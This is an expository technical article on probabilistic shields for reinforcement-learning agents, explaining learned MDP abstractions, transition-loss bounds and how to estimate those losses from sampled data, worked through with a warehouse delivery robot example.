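# Estimating the error of a learned abstraction from samples, and the state distribution over which it is averaged

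## Shields built on learned models

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Each action changes the environment and produces a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Some of its errors do damage, especially when it controls a physical machine. A shield is a component between the agent and the environment that blocks or replaces actions that are too likely to break a safety rule. To identify those actions, a designer needs a model of the environment that includes the probability of each outcome. Such a model is usually unavailable, so engineers learn one from data. How trustworthy the shield is then depends on how much the learned model differs from the real environment, and in which situations.

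### Environments, policies and episodes

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, a state might record position, speed and whether the robot carries a parcel, and the actions might be driving forward, turning and stopping. Wheels sometimes slip, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

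A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight with γ = 0.99, but almost none with γ = 0.9. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

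Training runs in episodes. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) describe three ways an episode can end: the agent achieves its objective, it enters an illegal state, or the simulation resets because the agent is stuck or out of time. They include the restart in the MDP itself as a special reset state, which the process eventually reaches under any policy and from which it starts again. This joins the separate episodes into one endless run, so we can define the share of time the agent spends in each state. If the agent spends one step in a hundred in the reset state, episodes last 100 steps on average.

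A safety specification states what must and must not happen. The most important form here is reach-avoid, in which the designer names a set of target states and a set of bad states. A run satisfies the specification if it enters a target state at some point and never enters a bad one. For the robot, the target is the parcel at its drop-off point, and the bad states are those where the robot has fallen. In a discounted version, reaching the target at step i counts for γⁱ instead of 1, so later success counts for less. Specifications can also be more complex. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

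Shields mostly enforce the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid task. A robot that never moves avoids falling but delivers nothing, so the incentive to deliver has to come from the reward.

### From a model to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning with the rule that the agent must never reach a bad state. In their example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield must intervene well before the edge, while the car can still stop, so it needs a model that covers what happens several steps later.

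An absolute rule works badly where chance plays a part. If every movement carries a tiny probability of a slip and a fall, the shield blocks every movement. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allowed a limited amount of risk. In the form that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) use in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the computation goes like this:

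1. Mark the bad states in the model and choose a horizon h, the number of steps to look ahead.
2. For every state, find the lowest probability of entering a bad state that any policy can achieve. One can work backwards. With no steps left, the lowest risk V₀(s) is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, it is still 1 in a bad state, and in any other state Vₖ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.
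3. For every action, compute risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₋₁(s′). This is the chance of failure if the agent takes action a now and behaves as carefully as possible afterwards.
4. Allow the action if its risk is at or below a threshold δ, and block it otherwise.
5. If no action in a state passes, allow only those with the lowest risk.

The sample code sets a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. Suppose that, under such a threshold, driving forward takes the robot to clear floor with probability 0.9 and to a slippery patch with probability 0.1. From clear floor it can always stay safe, but from the patch even the most careful policy falls with probability 0.3. The risk of driving forward is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the shield allows it. If the true probability of falling from the patch were 0.6, the risk would be 0.06 and the shield should block the action. The error would be in the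 estimates for a place the robot has not reached yet.

A pre-shield offers the agent only the permitted actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Shields also differ in the threshold for permitting an action. Jansen and colleagues permit an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk of any action in that state, so δ = 1 permits only the safest actions and δ = 0.5 permits any action with up to twice the lowest risk.

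Even when the model is perfect, the threshold does not cap the total risk over an episode, because the calculation in step 3 starts from the present state and ignores risks the agent has already run. For example, an agent might face fourteen states in a row, each offering a gamble with a 5% chance of a fall and a safe way out. Each gamble has a risk of exactly 0.05, so it passes, but an agent that takes all fourteen falls in about 51% of episodes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) constructs shields that do cap the total by keeping track of the history. The paper also proves that no shield can guarantee the cap without interfering with some safe policies.

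The horizon also matters. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested an environment in which the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but can end in an unsafe state. The trained policies failed in 40.1% of episodes with horizons of 75 steps or fewer, and in none with a horizon of 100 steps.

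### Where the model comes from

A complete MDP of a warehouse would be enormous, and most of it would have nothing to do with falling, so designers compute shields from an abstraction, a smaller MDP that stands in for the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues assumed that someone supplies a coarse abstraction, and required it to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do. Jansen and colleagues kept only the part of the environment relevant to safety, which in their experiments was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. They learned some of this part from data, counting the observed moves of other agents, such as the ghosts in PAC-MAN, and turning the counts into probabilities that predict how those agents behave. All later computation was exact, so the validity of the results, in their words, "only depends on the quality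 of the model".

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, went further and learned the whole abstraction, using a neural network trained on recorded runs of an existing policy. The abstraction consists of the small MDP, often called a latent model, with its own transition probabilities P̄ and rewards R̄, and an embedding φ, which maps each real state s to an abstract state φ(s). The latent model is smaller because many real states share one abstract state. The paper's aim was to verify trained policies, but a shield can use the same abstraction. At each step, the shield computes φ(s), looks up the risk of each action there, and blocks the actions that are too risky.

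Judging whether the abstraction is right means comparing two probability distributions over abstract states. The first is the distribution of φ(s′), where s′ is the real state that follows action a in the real state s. The second is the abstraction's own distribution, P̄(· | φ(s), a). If the two agree for every state and action, and φ never maps a bad state and a harmless one to the same abstract state, then the risks in the abstraction are the real risks. With learned models the two distributions agree only roughly, and the transition loss measures the average gap between them (a reward loss does the same for rewards).

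The condition on bad states is the easier one to meet. Delgrange and colleagues assume it holds, because a designer can label the states and make the embedding preserve the labels. A learned abstraction can therefore identify every fall correctly and still give the wrong probability of falling.

That can happen in two ways. The abstract states may be well chosen but the probabilities attached to them inaccurate, in which case more data helps. Or φ may merge real states that behave differently. If a dry ramp and a wet ramp share an abstract state, no single probability is correct for both. More data won't fix this, so the embedding has to change. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the training data don't show the need for that change. Two states differ sharply under one action and hardly at all under another, so a policy that almost always takes the second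 action produces data in which they look the same.

### Risk in the model, actions in the world

The shield compares its threshold with a risk computed in the model, but the risk may differ in the world where the agent acts. Heck and colleagues write that a shield enforces safe decisions "within the assumed model". Whether the model's risk matches the real risk is the main question when the model is learned, though one might overlook it when an expert has written and checked the model.

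*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares shields computed from estimated transition probabilities with shields computed from the true ones. It uses three simulated environments, in two variants each, and draws between 10 and 20,000 sample transitions for every state and action. The first shield treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. At small to moderate sample sizes, this shield often missed the required level of safety, though its agents frequently earned high rewards. Each safety figure rests on only three runs of 15 evaluation episodes, so the individual values are rough. The pattern is still what one would expect, because the observed frequency of a dangerous transition can fall below its true probability by chance, and a shield allows the actions whose estimated risk is low.

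That experiment also favored the learned model because it used the same number of samples for every state and action, which a simulator makes possible. An agent that collects data by following its own policy sees some states thousands of times and others hardly ever. Delgrange and colleagues point out that one can then be certain only of the model's average accuracy on the data collected.

### The delivery robot

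*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives an example of what can follow. An agent that delivers packages in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor, and it finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the training data do not include them. The example has no numbers, so here is a similar one that does.

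A delivery robot must bring parcels to a drop-off point without falling. In nine episodes out of ten its policy takes it down a ramp. In the tenth it passes along the edge of a loading dock. The learned model is exact everywhere except at the dock edge:

| Route | Share of episodes | True risk of falling | Risk in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dock edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

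The robot can fall nowhere else, so its chance of failure per episode is a weighted average of the two routes:

- in the world, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%;
- in the model, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091, or 9.1%.

If the specification permits failure in at most 10% of episodes, this policy meets it in the model but not in the real environment. A trial of 100 episodes might not reveal this, because the expected number of falls is 14 where the model predicts about nine, and chance alone commonly moves such a count up or down by three or four.

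An episode lasts 100 steps on average. The robot passes the dock edge in about one episode in ten, and passing it takes one step, so the robot spends 0.1% of its steps there. The model is exactly right on the other 99.9%. At the edge, its probability of a fall is too low by 0.49, which accounts for the whole gap of 4.9 percentage points between the predicted and true failure rates.

All these figures describe the robot under its own policy, without a shield. The model also ranks the safety of the two routes in the wrong order. In the model, the dock edge is ten times safer than the ramp, but in the warehouse it is five times more dangerous. A shield compares such numbers to decide what to block.

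## Transition loss, reward loss and the distribution behind them

The model in the robot example has one known error, but nobody knows in advance where a real learned model's errors are. Engineers therefore want a single measure of the model's overall error and a theorem that uses it to bound the error in the predicted failure rate. The usual measure is the transition loss, an average over states whose value depends on how much weight each state gets.

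### Defining the losses

For a state s and action a, write φP(· | s, a) for the real distribution of the next abstract state φ(s′). The model's own distribution is P̄(· | φ(s), a). The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a discrete abstraction, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all abstract states z:

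TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

At the dock edge, the robot falls or passes safely with probability 0.5 each, but the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.49. A distance of 0 means that the distributions agree, and a distance of 1 means that no abstract state is possible under both.

The transition loss L_P averages this distance over states and actions, and the reward loss L_R does the same for the difference in rewards:

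L_P = E[ TV( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ]

L_R = E[ |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)| ]

E is the average over s and a drawn from a stated distribution ξ. The robot spends 0.1% of its steps at the dock edge and the model is exact elsewhere, so L_P = 0.001 × 0.49 = 0.00049. If the model also overstated the reward for passing the edge by 1 and got every other reward right, L_R would be 0.001. The reward loss matters for predicting returns but not for predicting falls, which depend only on the transitions and on which states count as bad.

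When an abstraction has a distance between its states, researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the total variation distance (TV) when any two different states are exactly 1 apart.

A trivial abstraction can have a transition loss of zero. If φ maps every real state to the same abstract state, both distributions put all their probability on that state, so they agree. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) found that on Atari games, training mainly on the transition loss pushed all states towards a single point. For safety, the remedy is the condition from the previous section that φ keeps bad states apart from harmless ones. A model that merges everything else must then still predict how often the merged state leads to a fall, and L_P includes the errors in that prediction.

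### A maximum or an average

Gelada and colleagues developed the theory behind these losses. They wanted to compress complicated observations, such as screen images, into a few numbers that still suffice for predicting rewards. They started with global losses, which take the maximum over all states and actions instead of an average. The robot model's global transition loss is 0.49, a thousand times its average transition loss.

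A small global loss gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the error at every state, but it is usually impossible to measure. In a large environment, data from many regions are missing. Gelada and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore. They add that a model of limited size may do better to ignore regions that do not matter. An average loss also suits neural networks, which learn from random batches of data. They therefore used local losses, which are averaged over a distribution ξ, and proved a similar theorem for them. They acknowledge in a footnote that the predicted values may be inaccurate in states that the policy rarely visits.

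Delgrange and colleagues built on this theory for their learned abstraction, VAE-MDP, named after the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. VAE-MDP allows for randomness in the environment, whereas DeepMDP's experiments treat the environment as deterministic, which reduces the distance between two distributions to a distance between two points. The VAE-MDP abstraction is discrete, so standard verification software can process it, and the theorems about it apply to reach-avoid specifications as well as to rewards.

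VAE-MDP training minimizes a substitute for the transition loss, so successful training does not guarantee a small L_P, and one has to measure the loss afterwards. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced the substitute with an objective that contains the losses themselves. In their experiments, this produced simplified policies up to ten times faster, generally with a more accurate abstraction. The theorems below apply to a model however it is trained.

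### Which states count, and how much

In those theorems, ξ is the stationary distribution of the policy in the real environment. It satisfies

ξ(s′) = Σ ξ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s and a.

If a state has distribution ξ and the policy takes one step, the next state also has distribution ξ. The main proof depends on this property.

An episode lasts 1/ξ(reset) steps on average, so the expected number of visits to s per episode is ξ(s)/ξ(reset). For the dock edge this is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which matches the robot going there in one episode out of ten. Unlike the probabilities in ξ, which add up to 1, these counts add up to the mean episode length.

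A discounted visitation distribution gives more weight to early steps:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the robot passes two hazards equally often, one near the start of its route and the other near the end, they would have the same weight in ξ but different weights in d.

In practice the data often come from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the training program draws random batches. The agent's policy changed while it filled the buffer, so the buffer contains transitions from many policies. In their work on hierarchical controllers, Delgrange and colleagues first fill the buffer by random exploration and then add data from a policy that sometimes takes a random action. Suppose that half of the robot's buffer dates from a time when it took the dock edge in five episodes out of ten, with episodes of the same length. The edge then makes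 up 0.3% of the buffer, and the same model's loss over the buffer is 0.00147, three times its loss under the current policy.

Some training methods deliberately change how often each state is sampled. One version of VAE-MDP draws transitions more often if they start from a rarely seen abstract state, to stop the network from using only a handful of abstract states. In a small test environment, a circular track, Gelada and colleagues sampled all states and actions uniformly, so rarely visited states counted as much as common ones. Both choices can improve a model, but an average over such data is not the L_P in the theorems, and the proof no longer holds if it is used in place of L_P.

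### From the loss to the probability of success

Let v(s) be the discounted probability that the policy meets a reach-avoid specification from the real state s, and v̄(φ(s)) the corresponding probability in the model. The gap at s is g(s) = |v(s) − v̄(φ(s))|. Delgrange and colleagues proved in the VAE-MDP paper that the average gap over ξ is at most γL_P/(1 − γ).

The theorem has three conditions. The embedding must preserve the target and bad states. The process must settle into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Resetting between episodes ensures this under mild conditions. Finally, the policy must choose its actions based on φ(s) alone, since otherwise it could not run inside the model. A policy trained on raw observations does not meet the last condition, so VAE-MDP trains a simplified copy that does, and the guarantee applies to that copy.

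The proof takes five steps.

1. In a target state, v and v̄ are both 1, and in a bad state both are 0, so the gap is zero. In any other state, success has to come later, which costs a factor γ. Hence v(s) = γE[v(s′)], where s′ is the next real state, and v̄(φ(s)) = γE[v̄(z′)], where z′ is the next abstract state according to the model.

2. Subtract these equations, then add and subtract v̄(φ(s′)), the model's prediction for the place where the real environment ends up:

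   v(s) − v̄(φ(s)) = γE[v(s′) − v̄(φ(s′))] + γ(E[v̄(φ(s′))] − E[v̄(z′)])

The part containing v(s′) is the gap at the next state, passed back one step. The rest is the error added by modeling a single transition.

3. The new error compares the averages of one function, v̄, under two distributions. The values of v̄ lie between 0 and 1, and the averages of such a function differ by at most the TV between the distributions. (The extreme case is a function that equals 1 wherever the real distribution gives more probability than the model, and 0 elsewhere.) So the new error is at most γ times the TV at s, averaged over the policy's actions.

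4. Now average over s drawn from ξ, and call the average gap G. The new error contributes at most γL_P. The gap at the next state contributes at most γG, because the next state has distribution ξ too.

5. This gives G ≤ γG + γL_P, and therefore G ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ).

For the robot with γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.00049/0.01 = 0.0485. The error in the model's discounted success probability, averaged over the states where the robot spends its time, is therefore at most 4.85 percentage points.

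The proof holds for any choice of target and bad states that φ preserves, so one value of L_P can be used for many specifications. Delgrange and colleagues prove a stronger version using a bisimulation distance, which is the largest difference between a real state and its abstract counterpart over a family of discounted properties. The average of this distance over ξ has the same upper bound, γL_P/(1 − γ), even though the property with the largest difference may vary from state to state.

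A designer who wants to know how often the robot succeeds, regardless of when, needs a discount factor γ close to 1, because the discounted probability approaches the ordinary one only as γ approaches 1. But the bound grows with γ. It is 0.49 at γ = 0.999 and 4.9 at γ = 0.9999, and a bound above 1 gives no information about a probability.

Shields usually compute the risk over a fixed number of steps instead, and the same argument applies. The gap is zero with no steps left, and each further step adds at most L_P on average, so the average gap in the risk over h steps is at most h × L_P, or about 0.007 for the robot with h = 15. This bound holds for the risk under the policy that defines ξ, but the shields of the previous section compute the risk under the most careful policy, which may visit quite different states.

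### The version with rewards

For expected returns, the new error in step 2 also includes the difference between real and modeled rewards, and the predicted values no longer lie between 0 and 1. The average gap in the expected return is at most

(L_R + γ · K_V · L_P)/(1 − γ),

where K_V limits how much the model's values vary from one abstract state to another. In the Wasserstein version K_V is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the values change with distance, and the theorem assumes that the model has one. With TV, one can use the difference between the model's highest and lowest values.

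Delgrange and colleagues also allow K_V to be the largest absolute reward in the model divided by 1 − γ, which can be too small by a factor of two. For example, suppose an environment has two states, with rewards of ½ and −½ per step. The real process switches between them with probability 0.001 per step, while the model never switches, so L_P = 0.001 and L_R = 0. With γ = 0.9, the model's values are 5 and −5 and the real ones are about 4.912 and −4.912, a gap of 0.088 in both states. Setting K_V = 5 gives a bound of 0.045, which is smaller than the gap. Setting K_V = 10, the full difference between the model's two values, gives 0.090. The result for specifications is unaffected, because probabilities can differ by at most 1.

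### The gap at the start of an episode

A warehouse owner wants to know how often an episode that starts now will end in a fall, which a bound averaged over all visited states does not directly give. In the hierarchical-controller paper, Delgrange and colleagues use the average bound to derive one for this case.

The average gap G is a sum of terms ξ(s)g(s), none of them negative, so the reset state's term alone cannot exceed G. Hence g(reset) ≤ G/ξ(reset). From the reset state the process takes one step to a starting state, which costs one factor γ, so the gap at the start is g(reset)/γ. Inserting the bound on G gives

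gap at the start ≤ L_P/(ξ(reset)(1 − γ)).

For the robot, the bound is 0.00049/(0.01 × 0.01) = 4.9, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound is this large because it multiplies the loss L_P by the mean episode length and by 1/(1 − γ), a combined factor of 10,000. To certify the robot's success probability to within one percentage point, L_P would have to be at most 0.000001.

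The proof also derives the value at the start from the value at the reset state, which works if the specification carries on after a reset, so that a robot that runs out of time gets another try. But Delgrange and colleagues remark that designers often want the target reached before the episode ends. The reset state is then treated as a bad state, and its value is 0 in both the environment and the model whatever happens at the start, so it can no longer be used to derive the value at the start.

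### A tighter bound for tasks that end with the episode

For such tasks one can follow the error through a single episode. Let e(s) be the TV between the real and modeled transitions at s, averaged over the policy's actions. Steps 2 and 3 above show that in any state where the task is still undecided,

g(s) ≤ γE[g(s′)] + γe(s) ≤ E[g(s′)] + e(s).

The same inequality applies to g(s′), then to the gap at the state after that, and so on. Each substitution replaces a gap with the error at that state plus the gap at the next one. The substitutions stop when the robot reaches a target, a bad state or the reset state, because the gap there is zero. (This requires the embedding to keep the reset state separate, as it does with targets and bad states.) By this telescoping argument, the gap at a starting state is at most the expected sum of e(s) over the states the robot passes through.

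If the model also has the wrong distribution of starting states, that adds one more error. This error is e(reset), because the transition out of the reset state selects the starting state.

The robot visits s on average ξ(s)/ξ(reset) times per episode, so the expected total is at most

Σ e(s) · ξ(s)/ξ(reset) = L_P/ξ(reset).

The gap at the start is therefore at most L_P times the mean episode length, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). The bound also holds for γ = 1, so it covers the undiscounted probability of success. It implies the published inequality for tasks that end with the episode, where the published proof does not work.

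If a task continues past the reset, the sum keeps its powers of γ. With an exact distribution of starting states, the gap at the start is then at most γ/(1 − γ) times the transition loss averaged over the discounted distribution d. This bound resembles the average bound, but it applies to the start and weights the loss differently.

For the robot, the telescoping bound is 0.00049 × 100 = 0.049, which equals the real gap between the true and predicted failure rates. The bound is exact here because the transition that the model gets wrong determines the whole outcome. The robot fails if it falls and delivers the parcel if it does not, so the inequality in step 3 holds with equality.

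The bound can also be exact when the error is spread out. Suppose another robot needs 100 steps to reach its target and has a 0.1% chance of falling at each one, but its model includes no risk of falling. The robot falls in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.52% of episodes. Because those episodes end early, it takes 95.2 steps on average, each with an error of 0.001, so the bound is 95.2 × 0.001 = 0.0952, which matches the actual failure rate.

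The table compares the bounds for the delivery robot at two discount factors. The row for the global loss uses the corresponding theorem for a maximum, with 0.49 in place of L_P.

| What the bound limits | Formula | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over visited states | γL_P/(1 − γ) | 0.0485 | 0.49 |
| Gap at the start, published bound | L_P/(ξ(reset)(1 − γ)) | 4.9 | 49 |
| Gap at the start, telescoping bound | L_P/ξ(reset) | 0.049 | 0.049 |
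| Gap at every state, from the global loss | γ × 0.49/(1 − γ) | 48.5 | 490 |

The average bound and the telescoping bound are nearly equal at γ = 0.99, but only because the mean episode length of 100 steps happens to equal 1/(1 − γ). With episodes of 1,000 steps and the same L_P, the telescoping bound would be 0.49.

Even the telescoping bound can be far too pessimistic, because L_P adds up all errors regardless of their direction or consequences. If the model were wrong by 0.49 about whether the robot leaves the dock edge on the left or the right, and both sides were equally safe, L_P would be the same but the predicted failure rate would be correct. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the model keeps its error at the dock edge but puts the risk on the ramp at 15.4% instead of 10%, with the danger concentrated in a single step. It then predicts a failure rate of 14%, which is exactly right,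 but its transition loss has doubled to 0.00098 and the bound allows for a gap of 9.8 percentage points.

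## Estimating the losses from sampled transitions

L_P compares the real distribution of next abstract states with the model's distribution. The model's distribution can be read directly from the model, but the real one is unknown, and the agent observes only one sample from it per step.

### One next state per visit

Each time the delivery robot passes the dock edge, it either falls or gets past. One visit gives one outcome, but computing the total variation distance requires the probabilities of all outcomes. We could estimate these from many visits to the same state, but positions and speeds are continuous, so the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues note in the VAE-MDP paper that one would need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and enough sampled next states from each. One sample is enough only if the environment is deterministic,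 as Gelada and colleagues assumed.

Pooling all visits to the same abstract state doesn't work either, because errors in opposite directions cancel before the distance is measured. Suppose φ merges a dry ramp, where the robot never slips, with a wet ramp, where it slips 20% of the time, and the robot visits both equally often. A model that predicts a 10% chance of slipping matches the pooled frequency but is wrong by 0.1 on each ramp. With plenty of data, pooling can underestimate L_P but not overestimate it.

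The VAE-MDP paper instead treats each observed next state as a distribution of its own, with all the probability on φ(s′). Its distance from the model's distribution is half the sum of two parts. The model is too low by 1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a) on the state that occurred, and too high by the same total on all the others. The distance is therefore simply 1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a), and the estimate is its average over T recorded steps:

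L̂_P = (1/T) Σ [1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ)]

Estimating the losses requires only recorded transitions and the model's probabilities. The estimated reward loss is the average absolute difference between each reward received and the model's reward.

As the amount of data grows, L̂_P approaches an upper bound on L_P that may exceed L_P. The real distribution at a state is the average of the single-outcome distributions the agent might observe there. By Jensen's inequality, the distance from an average to a fixed distribution is never more than the average of the distances, so scoring outcomes one at a time gives an expected error at least as large as the true one.

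### The score of a perfect model

If p(z) is the real probability of abstract state z and q(z) is the model's, the expected score at a state is 1 − Σ p(z)q(z). This is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 for a perfect model of a fair coin and 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 for a perfect model of a 10% slip, although the true distance is zero in both cases.

The estimate exceeds the true distance by Σ min(p(z), q(z)) · (1 − max(p(z), q(z))). This excess is zero if either the environment or the model is deterministic at that state. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is sensitive to the model's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in many cases.

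A more awkward consequence is that the estimate can rank models in the wrong order. If the robot really slips with probability 0.1 and the model's probability is q, the expected score is 0.1 + 0.8q:

| Slip probability in the model | True distance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The model without any slips gets the best score. Every number in the last column is still a valid upper bound, but an engineer who picks the model with the lowest estimate may pick one that leaves out rare accidents. This matters in practice because Delgrange and colleagues selected their models partly by this estimate, weighing it against the policy's performance.

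The delivery robot shows the same effect. Suppose each route has one dangerous step and everything else is deterministic. The ramp's dangerous step makes up 0.9% of all steps and the dock edge 0.1%, so the estimate approaches 0.009 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00212, more than four times the true L_P of 0.00049. Correcting the model's error at the dock edge would not change this estimate, because the robot falls there half the time and every model that allows only falling and not falling gets an average score of 0.5. If the engineer left that error in place and also set the model's risk on the ramp to zero, the estimate would drop to 0.0014, even though the model would then predict a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 14%.

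### How many steps

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of T independent values between 0 and 1 falls below its expectation by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives T = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). With that many samples, L_P is at most L̂_P + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

The VAE-MDP paper limits the errors of both losses in both directions. Any of these four limits can fail, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(4/δ). For transitions, the error it limits is the distance from L̂_P to the upper bound, so the excess described above remains. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the four limits require 21,911 steps, compared with 14,979 for an upper limit on L_P alone. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to 0.005 raises 21,911 only to 33,424, but halving ε quadruples the number of steps.

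Estimating the loss precisely enough to bound values takes many samples. The average gap in the probability of success is at most γL_P/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 any uncertainty about L_P is multiplied by 99. Keeping the margin in the value gap at 0.05 therefore requires knowing L_P to within about 0.0005. For this precision, the formula in the hierarchical-controller paper by Delgrange and colleagues requires 5.99 million steps. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that paper, tightens this slightly to 5.87 million.

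That margin comes on top of 99 × L̂_P. More data shrinks the margin but not L̂_P, which must be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative. Even a perfect model can exceed this threshold. If the robot slips with probability 1% at every step, a perfect model scores 0.0198 and the bound is 1.96.

One could instead ignore the model and count falls. By the same inequality, 600 episodes, or 60,000 steps, give an upper limit on the robot's failure rate with a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence. This is about a hundredth of the six million steps. Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have, while most of the robot's scores are zero. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, and would require only about 55,000 steps if the designer knew in advance that the average score was at most 0.00212. Counting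 falls still has the advantage of measuring the failure rate itself, without the excess. The model is worth using when many specifications can share one value of L_P.

### Correlated steps

All these figures are for independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run are not independent. A robot on a wet floor will probably still be on a wet floor one step later, so a hundred such steps contain much less information than a hundred independent samples. The VAE-MDP paper and the 2024 version of the hierarchical-controller paper nevertheless apply the ordinary inequality to a single run. The 2025 version refers to a set of transitions drawn from the stationary distribution ξ, which fits the inequality if each transition is drawn independently.

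Hoeffding's inequality has a version for Markov chains. Take any function of the state with values between 0 and 1, and average it over T steps of a run that starts in the stationary distribution. The probability that the average is too low by ε or more is at most

exp(−2Tε² · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

Here λ is the largest correlation between a numerical feature of the current state and a numerical feature of the next. If λ = 0, this is the ordinary inequality. Otherwise, the number of steps has to grow by a factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), because the correlation between features k steps apart is at most λᵏ, and 1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

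For example, suppose only the warehouse floor varies, switching between dry and wet with probability 0.01 per step. Then λ = 0.98 and the factor is 99, so 14,979 steps become about 1.5 million. The true requirement is higher because the score depends on a transition and not just on a state. To account for this, one can split the error into two parts and divide δ equally between them. The Markov version of the inequality applies to the expected score at each visited state, and the ordinary inequality, in its martingale form, applies to the chance variation around it. The total is then about 2.2 million steps.

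The designer doesn't know λ, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities. λ equals 1, which makes the factor infinite, whenever the current state fully determines some feature of the next state, such as a step counter in episodes of fixed length.

Resets avoid this problem because separate episodes of a fixed policy are independent. Suppose no episode lasts longer than H steps, counting the reset. For each sample, we pick a number t between 1 and H at random, run an episode and keep its t-th transition. If the episode ends before step t, we discard it and start again with a new t. The chance of keeping a transition from state s is proportional to the number of visits to s per episode, so the kept transitions follow ξ exactly, and the ordinary inequality applies to them. With episodes of exactly 100 steps, 14,979 samples take 14,979 episodes, or at most 1.5 million steps. When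 all episodes have the same length, averaging over every step of each episode gives the same guarantee.

### Where the run starts

If the samples come from one long run, the inequalities also assume that the first state follows the stationary distribution. A real run starts wherever someone places the robot, so designers usually discard the first part of it, but nobody knows exactly how much to discard.

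A stationary run begins at the reset state with probability ξ(reset). So if a stationary run gives a misleading estimate with probability at most δ, a run that always begins at the reset state does so with probability at most δ/ξ(reset). To correct for this, we multiply δ by ξ(reset) before computing the number of steps. For the robot, this means dividing δ by 100, which raises the number of steps needed from 14,979 to 38,005, before any allowance for correlation.

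Such corrections don't help if the data come from the wrong part of the episode. If an engineer records only the first 20 steps and the dock edge comes at step 60, the hazard never appears in the data, however many episodes she records. The data must also come from the policy whose values the designer wants to certify, which rules out a replay buffer filled during training.

### Data the model has not seen

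Hoeffding's inequality also requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the test data. Suppose an engineer tosses a fair coin once, sees heads, and builds a model from the observed frequencies, so the model gives heads probability 1. Its measured error is 0 on that same toss but averages 0.5 on new tosses, which is its true distance from the coin. If the engineer reuses the training data for testing, the result may therefore no longer be an upper bound on the true error.

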